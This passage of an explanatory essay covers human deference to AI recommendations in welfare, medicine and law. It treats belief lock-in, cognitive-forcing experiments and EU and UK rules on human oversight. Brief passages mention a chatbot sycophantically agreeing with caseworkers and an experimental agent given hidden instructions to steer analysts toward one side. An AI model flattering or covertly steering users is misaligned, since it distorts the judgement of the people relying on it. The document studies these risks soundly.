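Kolt and colleagues are more hopeful. They survey *legal alignment*, the study of how to design AI systems that follow the law. Law is an attractive standard partly because its content updates "automatically" as legislatures amend it and courts reinterpret it. A developer doesn't have to guess what society now thinks about couples with separate homes, because the law has procedures for settling that.

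This works well for enacted changes in the law, provided the system consults current texts. The standard updates automatically, but someone still has to update the software. Kolt and colleagues accept that developers will need to keep revising both the legal materials and the tests of whether a system follows them. How quickly they can do so depends on where the rule is stored, since rewriting a system's standing instructions may take far less work than retraining it. The law itself is also often slow to respond to new technology, which Kolt and colleagues call the "pacing problem".

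The answer works less well for reinterpretation, which starts when someone departs from the accepted reading. If software applied the published law perfectly to every claim, the first unusual ruling would have to come from elsewhere, such as a judge willing to consider a claimant's appeal. Kolt and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems that never contest entrenched interpretations would create new problems. The automatic updating therefore still relies on people who are free to disagree with the accepted reading.

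An AI system may not pick up everyday practice at all. The law covers only a small part of what a community values, and it often tolerates conduct that it formally forbids. Kolt and colleagues mention drivers who break the speed limit in a medical emergency. A self-driving car that always obeyed the limit would not follow this custom.

Another reply to Crootof is that courts have always resisted change. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares an AI system's training data to precedent, the past rulings that guide and constrain later ones and sometimes make judges follow decisions they disagree with. If that is acceptable in a court, it isn't obvious why it should be alarming in software. Crootof agrees that the common law is already conservative, but argues that AI would make it more so.

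Comparing software that learns from past decisions with legal precedent is useful mainly for the differences. Precedent gives weight to a court's authority, so one supreme court ruling can outweigh thousands of routine decisions, while software that goes by the majority counts them all equally. Judges also publish reasons that a later judge can challenge, and a court can overrule itself. Judges eventually retire, too, leaving old rulings to be applied by people who didn't grow up with them. A designer could imitate some of this by giving more weight to higher courts and storing their reasons, but learning from past cases doesn't by itself give software these features.

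Software is in one respect easier to change than a court. An agency could update every caseworker's software overnight to apply a new interpretation of a rule, while persuading thousands of caseworkers to drop an old habit might take years. Whoever controls the update can therefore change the rule very quickly, with or without public debate.

### When people learn from the system

The model of blocked change treats caseworkers' opinions as fixed. If the software also shapes what they think, support for a new reading may never build up.

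A prediction is *performative* when acting on it changes the outcomes that people later use to judge or retrain the system. Suppose seasonal workers and other claimants commit fraud at the same rate, 10 percent, but the software gives seasonal workers higher scores. The office therefore investigates 80 of every 100 seasonal workers and 20 of every 100 other claimants, and finds about eight frauds in the first group and two in the second. Software that counted only the frauds found would then treat seasonal workers as four times as risky. Caseworkers could make the same mistake, because the records would seem to confirm the scores. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Hartzog and Silbey cite, warn that predictive AI does not account for the effects of its own decisions.

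People can also absorb a bias from an AI directly. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) found that AI systems trained on slightly biased human judgements exaggerated the bias, and that people who then interacted with those systems became more biased. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) caution in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this kind of evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

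Qiu and colleagues propose that the feedback loop between people and language models can fix beliefs in place across a population. Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making noisy measurements, which on their own would eventually lead to the true value. But the users and the AI also learn from each other. As in Amin and colleagues' model, the users double-count evidence because they don't account for the AI's view already including their own, and the AI then learns from the resulting estimates.

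Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. Confidence that the AI expresses goes out to all the users, and after a full round trip it comes back multiplied by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

When the number of users multiplied by both weights is below 1, the echo fades and the group's beliefs come to match the measurements. When the product is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes ever more certain of a false value. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1. Raising both weights to 0.2 makes it 4, and lowering them to 0.05 makes it 0.25. In 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1, every group settled on a false value.

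Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so the threshold may be less alarming than it looks for an AI with millions of users. Fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge that don't depend on users also work against lock-in. The theorem shows that the group misses the true value, but it doesn't show that the group misses by much. It also assumes that a true value exists, and there isn't one for the meaning of "live together". For a judgement call like that, the closest equivalent to missing the true value is a loss of variety in people's views.

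Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loss in a simulation with 100 agents, all running on the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents' opinions came from an online debating forum and covered subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an authority that seemed to be an expert but only summarised their own opinions. In one run, opinions that had formed two opposing clusters had converged closely after 200 rounds. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't test how readily people would defer to such an authority.

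Evidence from real users is more mixed. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, the variety of concepts in people's messages fell suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower. Qiu and colleagues read this as the first real-world evidence of the loop. But they also found that variety sometimes increased over time, possibly because people were learning to use the models for more things. A new version might also attract different users or different kinds of request, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's beliefs changed.

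Machines may also change informal norms between people without anyone proposing a new rule. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate over several rounds. Braking and steering assistance affected how people returned each other's concessions. The researchers would have missed this if they had measured only each pair's immediate performance.

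### When AI writes the rules

AI can also draft new rules. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had drafted it. The councillor who proposed it revealed this afterwards. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to help write its laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. Kolt and colleagues cite legal scholars who are discussing AI-written legislation, judicial opinions and constitutions.

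Kolt and colleagues see three problems. Laws may lose legitimacy if people no longer take part in making them. An AI system may be unable to give the public explanation that lawmakers owe. And if AI systems help write the laws that govern AI systems, the subjects of the law are in effect writing it without the authority to do so. They compare this last problem to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to regulate it.

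Porto Alegre's elected councillors did vote for the ordinance, and legislators have long voted on bills that aides or lobbyists drafted. But people can ask a lobbyist who is paying and what the client wants. The councillors had no reason to ask similar questions about the ordinance, because they thought a colleague had written it.

AI can change a rule less visibly when it is used to write official guidance. Suppose the welfare office uses a language model to summarise how caseworkers have been applying "live together". In the earlier example, 60 percent of caseworkers favour the new reading, but 58 percent of decisions still follow the old one because of deference. The summary correctly gives the old reading as the usual practice, and the office publishes it as guidance. Caseworkers who disagree must then go against an official document as well as the software. Although each step was accurate,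 an accident of the original training data has become policy without anyone deciding that it should.

Something similar already happens in AI development. Kolt and colleagues note that developers use both human and AI-generated feedback during training to judge a model's outputs against written principles. People write a principle such as "uphold fairness", but an AI partly decides what it means in practice, and later models learn from that interpretation.

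Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's part in lawmaking and having people make the consequential decisions, though they allow that views on this may change. But a legislator who approves a long AI-written bill can defer to the AI just as a caseworker does. It might be safer for the legislature to settle the disputed questions first, such as whether three nights should count and whether a separate rent matters, and use AI only for the wording. Even then, someone would have to check the draft for choices the legislators hadn't noticed they were making. For example, a clause that counts nights "at the claimant's address" would leave out couples who always stay at the partner's.

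## Which changes to design and working practice reduce deference?

A welfare office could get its caseworkers to override the fraud score more often by telling them not to trust it. That would improve decisions only if most of the scores they overrode were wrong. The best-known remedy for deference made people accept fewer of an AI's errors but barely changed their overall accuracy.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

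*Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient, with an explanation, and was wrong a quarter of the time.

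Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
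| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have made people less accurate. Judging from the figures, they picked the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without it. An office might accept that loss of accuracy if wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than wrongly continuing one.

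People found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong, so an office that chooses software by staff satisfaction may choose badly. Forcing designs also take time, since a 30-second wait on each of forty claims adds twenty minutes to the day.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. The difference appeared mainly on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement. Both groups got better at picking the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points.

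### Doctors who answered first

A more recent trial found no benefit from forcing people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

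The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing. In fact, they had set it to be right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none in the last block. In that block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a clue that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52 percent of the time and the others 65 percent. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, those who had answered first accepted 48 percent of its errors and the others 35 percent. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, but when the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

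The trial gives better evidence that forcing people to answer first didn't help than that it did harm. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks, and that difference was statistically significant. But each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap in the last block runs from 27 points in favour of seeing the AI first to 2 points in favour of answering first.

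### Why a first answer may not survive

Forcing people to answer before they see the AI's advice may fail because they cannot judge the case without help. If their first answer is little better than a guess, they have no good reason to resist the AI. This seems to have happened in an experiment reported in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-four people identified objects in blurred pictures, first alone and then with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers used brain activity to estimate how hard each person found each picture. On easy pictures, people and the AI together did better than either alone. On hard ones, people accepted far more of the AI's errors, even though they had always answered first.

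This doesn't fully explain the heart-sound trial. The accuracy of participants' first answers stayed about the same throughout, and from the second block on, those answers were more accurate than the final ones they gave with the AI. But participants became less confident in their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported 96 percent accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

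If they believed that figure, giving way was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 75 percent of the time alone, and the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the chance that it is the AI is

0.96 × 0.25 / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%

If the AI is really right only half the time, the chance is 25 percent. Forcing led the doctors to form their own opinion, but they did not learn from it that the 96 percent figure no longer applied.

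Forcing can also fail when people write text instead of choosing an answer. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people write replies to workplace questions with a language model's help. Forcing improved the quality of the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the model's false statements. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A caseworker writing a decision letter could likewise describe the claimant's wages accurately and then paste in the system's wrong description.

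First answers may still be useful to the hospital. The same 75 percent accurate doctor's first answers would differ from those of a 90 percent accurate AI on about 30 percent of recordings. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50 percent, they would differ on half. A hospital that logged first answers could notice this increase in disagreement even if every doctor eventually deferred to the AI.

### Explanations that make checking easier

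Several experiments have found that people accept more of an AI's recommendations when they come with explanations, although designers often add explanations to help people spot faulty reasoning. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task saved time but did not reduce automation bias, and sometimes increased it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine the explanation itself.

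Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer another reason. People will often skip checking an explanation if it takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, using an AI that picked the right exit 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

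The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, it reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit. Solving a maze that size is slow, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is much quicker. In further experiments, explanations that took less effort to check reduced over-reliance more. For example, a written list of turns is harder to check than a line on the maze.

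This seems to conflict with *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024). In an experiment on 200 people, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones, and may have increased it for the hardest. The two results are compatible if the tasks were hard in different ways. A big maze takes a lot of work to solve but has one clear answer, and the highlighted path saves most of that work. In other decisions, several answers look plausible, and seeing which features influenced the AI doesn't show which answer is right.

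In the welfare office, likewise, a caseworker can spot the duplicate in seconds if the software puts the two identical wage reports side by side, but has nothing to check if it shows only that "irregular income" added 12 points to the score. Lumbroso cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

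The maze experiments were a favourable test of explanations, because the explanation always exposed the error. A chatbot can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer. An explanation can point a caseworker to the facts and rulings relevant to whether three nights a week counts as "living together", but it cannot settle that question as clearly as a line through a wall shows that a route through a maze is wrong.

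A *partial explanation* leaves some of the work to the reader. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. Both tasks have answers that people can check, so the result may not apply to judgement calls.

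### A warning about bias

An explanation can also warn people that the AI may be unfair. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole in cases based on real criminal records. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The AI was right in half the cases, and the researchers generated the charts at random.

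The charts did not significantly reduce deference. People agreed with the AI in 56.6 percent of cases with a chart and 58.9 percent without one. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. People rated the version with charts 65 out of 100 for usability, compared with 73 for the recommendation alone.

The main result is that decisions became fairer. For each person, the researchers measured the gap between accuracy on Black and white candidates, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. But people made different numbers of decisions in each condition, and a gap measured this way shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Even an unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time for both groups will show a gap by chance. The last column gives the average gap that chance alone would produce.

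| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap found | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The gap therefore fell by about as much as it would have if neither the AI nor the chart had any effect on bias. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not significantly affect their results, but the calculation above suggests they did. A fair test would give each person the same number of decisions in every condition.

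### Planted errors and second readers

The office can also change how it organises the work, for example by mixing known errors into the caseworkers' claims and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. If a system is wrong on one claim in a hundred, planting four more errors per hundred claims raises the rate to about one in twenty. This might keep caseworkers alert, since people in the image experiments missed targets more often when targets were rare.

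That reasoning makes planted errors promising, but it doesn't show that they reduce deference in a working office. Researchers have mainly used them to measure deference, and even that takes many planted errors. If a caseworker catches 10 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The office must also make sure that no real claimant loses money because someone accepted a planted error.

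Researchers have more direct evidence on independent second readers. Berger and colleagues examined cases where one person had already disagreed with the AI. A second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer also disagreed with it in 47 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong and 29 percent of the cases where it was right.

Suppose an office overrides the AI only when both people disagree with it, on decisions with two possible answers. If *a* is the share of disputed cases in which the AI is right, the office gains over the AI alone when

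0.47(1 − *a*) > 0.29*a*, which means *a* < about 62%

If the first reader could override the AI alone, the office would gain only when *a* was below 50 percent. The second reader therefore helps, but not enough to make every dispute worth pursuing. The extra work is modest because the second reader sees only disputed cases. The arrangement does not catch errors that the first reader accepts, so an office worried about deference would also need to send the second reader some undisputed cases.

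### Fewer approvals and more time

Asking people to approve fewer things should reduce approval fatigue if the office chooses the right ones. In the fact-checking study described earlier, accuracy rose when people took over only the cases the AI was unsure about. The study tested how to divide the work and did not test whether people became more attentive.

An office could also send people a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident, to check for errors, but a small sample is better for estimating the error rate than for catching errors. If 20 of 1,000 confident decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain one error on average.

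Protected time is hard to pay for, since ten minutes on each of forty claims adds up to almost seven hours. The experiments don't show that time alone reduces deference. Buçinca and colleagues found that a 30-second wait helped, but it came before people saw the suggestion, when they could form their own view. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, slower participants rejected more wrong figures but also more correct ones. Extra time may do more good if the caseworker spends it gathering evidence the system lacks, for example by phoning the claimant.

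Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In one of the maze experiments, over-reliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose, but the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no meaningful difference. Neither experiment shows what would happen in a job where people also fear blame.

### Practice without the AI

If long use of automation weakens people's skills, they may need regular practice without it. The evidence comes mostly from studies of learning rather than of reviewing AI recommendations. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes a study of essay writing. People who first wrote without AI showed better recall and wrote better essays when they later got access to it than people who had relied on AI from the start. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that the Allegheny County call screeners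 benefited from having learned the job before the tool existed.

People who have the chance to practise may not take it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested two ways to discourage learners from asking a chatbot for complete answers. Feedback on their own thinking reduced these requests. A reward made learners use the chatbot less overall, but they still asked for complete answers on 62.8 percent of the items. Neither significantly changed how often learners asked for guidance instead of an answer.

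When people practise unaided on live cases, they lose the AI's help on those cases. A welfare office could avoid this by having caseworkers practise on closed claims whose outcome is known, which would also give them feedback they rarely get in ordinary work. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the AI's recommendation might preserve diagnostic skill even where it doesn't improve the immediate decision, but their trial was too short to test this.

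### Current error rates and useful records

Showing reviewers an error rate could help them decide when to defer to the AI, but the heart-sound trial illustrates the danger of an outdated one. The 96 percent figure given to doctors described the AI in testing, not the AI they were using. Everyone in the trial received this figure, so the trial can't show how much it contributed to their deference. An office would need to update its figure and break it down by type of claim. A system that is right on 95 percent of all claims could be right on only 60 percent of those from seasonal workers, and the overall figure would encourage caseworkers to defer on the claims they should check carefully.

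Individual reviewers are also badly placed to notice that a system is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers monitor a system's performance across many patients and combine this with what doctors report. The fault in Allegheny County shows why such monitoring could matter. Screeners there corrected many of the wrong scores one by one, but the fault continued.

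Logged overrides help only if they reach someone who can change the system and contain enough information to act on. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision come with a condition under which it would have gone the other way. A caseworker might write, "I would have stopped payment if the two wage reports had come from different employers." Someone maintaining the system could then look for other claims with duplicate reports. Lumbroso also suggests testing such records by having another reader use them to predict what the decision would be if the facts changed.

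So far, the evidence for this proposal comes from examples in Lumbroso's own projects, not controlled trials. The proposal could also increase deference if only overrides need a written condition, because accepting the AI's recommendation becomes the easier choice, as it did for Beck and colleagues' participants when they had to type corrections. To counter this, an office could ask for a written condition on a random sample of both acceptances and overrides.

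### What the AI system can do

An AI system might also encourage people to judge for themselves, for example by stating its uncertainty. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which information about uncertainty made people more sceptical and reduced over-reliance. But in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw only its explanation.

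The value of a warning depends on how well it picks out errors. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the system marks 20 as uncertain. If 8 of the errors are among those 20, the caseworker knows where to look. If the system marks recommendations at random, only about 2 of the errors will be among them, and the warning is useless. It is also useless if the system marks every recommendation as uncertain.

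A system could also present the best case for each side without making a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, people who received a recommendation shifted their threshold, but those who received only help with the evidence did not. This approach requires more reading, which people don't always do. It works better for deciding whether a couple "live together" than for catching a double-counted wage, because a persuasive case for fraud would make that plain error harder to see.

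Asking for the user's view first is a conversational form of cognitive forcing, so it may fail for the same reasons. It also creates a risk that the chatbot will sycophantically agree with the caseworker, who may then mistake the agreement for an independent second opinion. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's advice more when it matched their own judgement. The software could avoid sycophantic agreement by recording its own answer before it receives the caseworker's.

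A chatbot can also ask questions about the reasoning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logic more accurately when the AI framed its explanations as questions than when it stated them. For the welfare claim, a system might ask, "Could these two wage reports describe the same month?" This directs the caseworker to the evidence but leaves the conclusion to them. The choice of question still influences the caseworker, who may overlook the tenancy agreement while thinking about wages.

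Anthropic included some of these aims in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude need not give a programming lesson to someone who only wants working code.

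Anthropic's studies of deference don't show whether this guidance works. In the trial with 50 analysts, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for one side, which is nearly the opposite of what the constitution describes. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution. A direct test would randomly assign analysts to an agent that presents both options evenly or to one that recommends an option, then compare how often their choices follow the agent's leaning.

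Users might not like such conduct even if it reduced deference, since people in Sharma and colleagues' study rated the conversations most likely to distort their judgement more highly.

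## What does the law ask of the human reviewer?

A welfare office can try any of these remedies voluntarily, but the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will soon require many organisations to make human review work. The Act's rules on human oversight cover *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in decisions about welfare benefits, education and asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

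### What the AI Act requires

The Act splits responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the provision as amended up to July 2026, sets out the provider's part. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to do five things:

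| Required ability | In the welfare office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that scores are less reliable for seasonal workers |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a plausible 87 can still be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 87 is a probability or a ranking |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Keep paying despite the score |
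| Interrupt the system safely | Halt all stop letters when a fault appears |

Most of these abilities match conditions in Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight. The powers to override and interrupt the system amount to causal power, and understanding the system and its output amounts to epistemic access. But Article 14 has little on self-control beyond awareness of automation bias, and nothing on intentions, so a caseworker could have all five abilities and still knowingly send a wrongful stop letter.

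Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

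A second check also helps less if the same faces fool both people. Suppose each checker confirms 30 percent of false matches. Both would confirm 9 percent if their mistakes were independent, but 21 percent if the second checker confirms 70 percent of the false matches that the first confirmed.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation using the AI system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and, if the system seems to pose a risk, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. People affected by the system's decisions have a right to know that the organisation is using it.

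"Support" could include enough time to read a file, but Article 26 sets no minimum time and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but if a family wins an appeal a year after losing its payments, the record of what the caseworker saw may already be gone.

None of these duties applies yet. Legislators had planned to start most of the high-risk rules in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as welfare and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities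 must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A welfare office that buys its scoring software in 2027, before the rules apply, and leaves the design alone could wait until August 2030 to comply.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

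The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer, since a decision made by a person falls outside Article 22. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap with guidelines adopted in 2018, which say that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

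The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

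In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank, which did have to explain, generally wouldn't know how the scoring worked.

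In their ruling, the judges relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led lenders to refuse "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out. If the person who receives a score defers to it, that can therefore change the score's legal status. If caseworkers stopped payment on nearly every claim with a high fraud score, a claimant could argue that the score was the real decision. It is less clear how far the ruling extends to an office that produces its own scores, because the judges were partly worried about a gap between two organisations.

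But a high rate of agreement with the system doesn't prove deference. A court looking only at that rate couldn't tell a careful caseworker using an accurate system from one who hardly reads the files.

Article 22 may change. In a position paper, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final law come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

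### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its rules on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Fraud scoring is a form of profiling, so the more a caseworker relies on the score, the harder it is to call their involvement meaningful. The Act sets no minimum review time or level of skill for the reviewer, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

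The British test resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, but failing it has milder consequences. An EU office whose caseworkers only rubber-stamp a score needs one of the exceptions, which for a public agency usually means a law that authorises the practice. In Britain, such decisions are generally lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

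In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight more strictly, as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, though it isn't offering a legal interpretation. One of the hypothetical caseworkers described earlier lowered accuracy by overriding too many correct answers. If that caseworker reads every file and has full authority to change the result, their involvement would probably pass the British test, but it would fail the EDPS's definition if quality means accuracy. An inspector can check authority and procedure by visiting the office, but has to measure results to know whether decisions improved.

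### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that most such rules rest on a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green's first objection is that all of them assume abilities, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and knowing when to override it, that the evidence suggests people mostly lack.

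Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. If critics show that a welfare agency's fraud score is unreliable, the agency can reply that a caseworker always makes the final decision, and keep using the score. If a family then wrongly loses its payments, the caseworker becomes the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame while the officials who bought the software escape scrutiny.

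The objection about ability goes too far if it means that people can never do the job. Call screeners in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County did better than the tool under most ways of weighing the errors. But those results came from measuring what reviewers did, whereas the policies Green criticises are based on the assumption that reviewers will succeed. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done with a flawed system if it had no reviewer to cite as a safeguard.

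Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could refuse approval. If caseworkers in a trial caught only 20 of 100 planted errors, the agency would have to redesign the review, find a better system or drop the plan, rather than answer critics by promising that a caseworker would check every claim.

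This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it has problems. Staff may be more careful in a trial than after a year of routine work, so the agency would have to repeat the test. A test with known answers can't show whether caseworkers interpret "live together" well. The reviewing body might also defer to the agency's experts, much as a caseworker defers to a score. A fair test would compare the new arrangement with the one it replaces. If caseworkers make more mistakes without the software than with it, rejecting the software because human oversight is imperfect would leave claimants worse off.

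### Why keep a person there anyway?

A duty to involve a person can be worth having even if that person catches few errors, because it gives claimants someone who can hear their side and change the result. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA shows how hard it is to contest a score when one organisation calculates it and another acts on it. An appeal officer could hear claimants without a caseworker reviewing every claim beforehand, but only those who appeal. In Michigan, many people accused of fraud never saw the questionnaires that could have cleared them. Reviewing claims before payments are stopped also protects people who don't know how to complain, or who would lose their home before an appeal succeeded.

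The duty also makes somebody answerable for the decision, though not necessarily the caseworker. A head of office who chose the software and set the workload may be a better candidate, since a junior official who would be blamed for a bad decision has the same incentive to accept a recommendation as a doctor who fears a malpractice suit.

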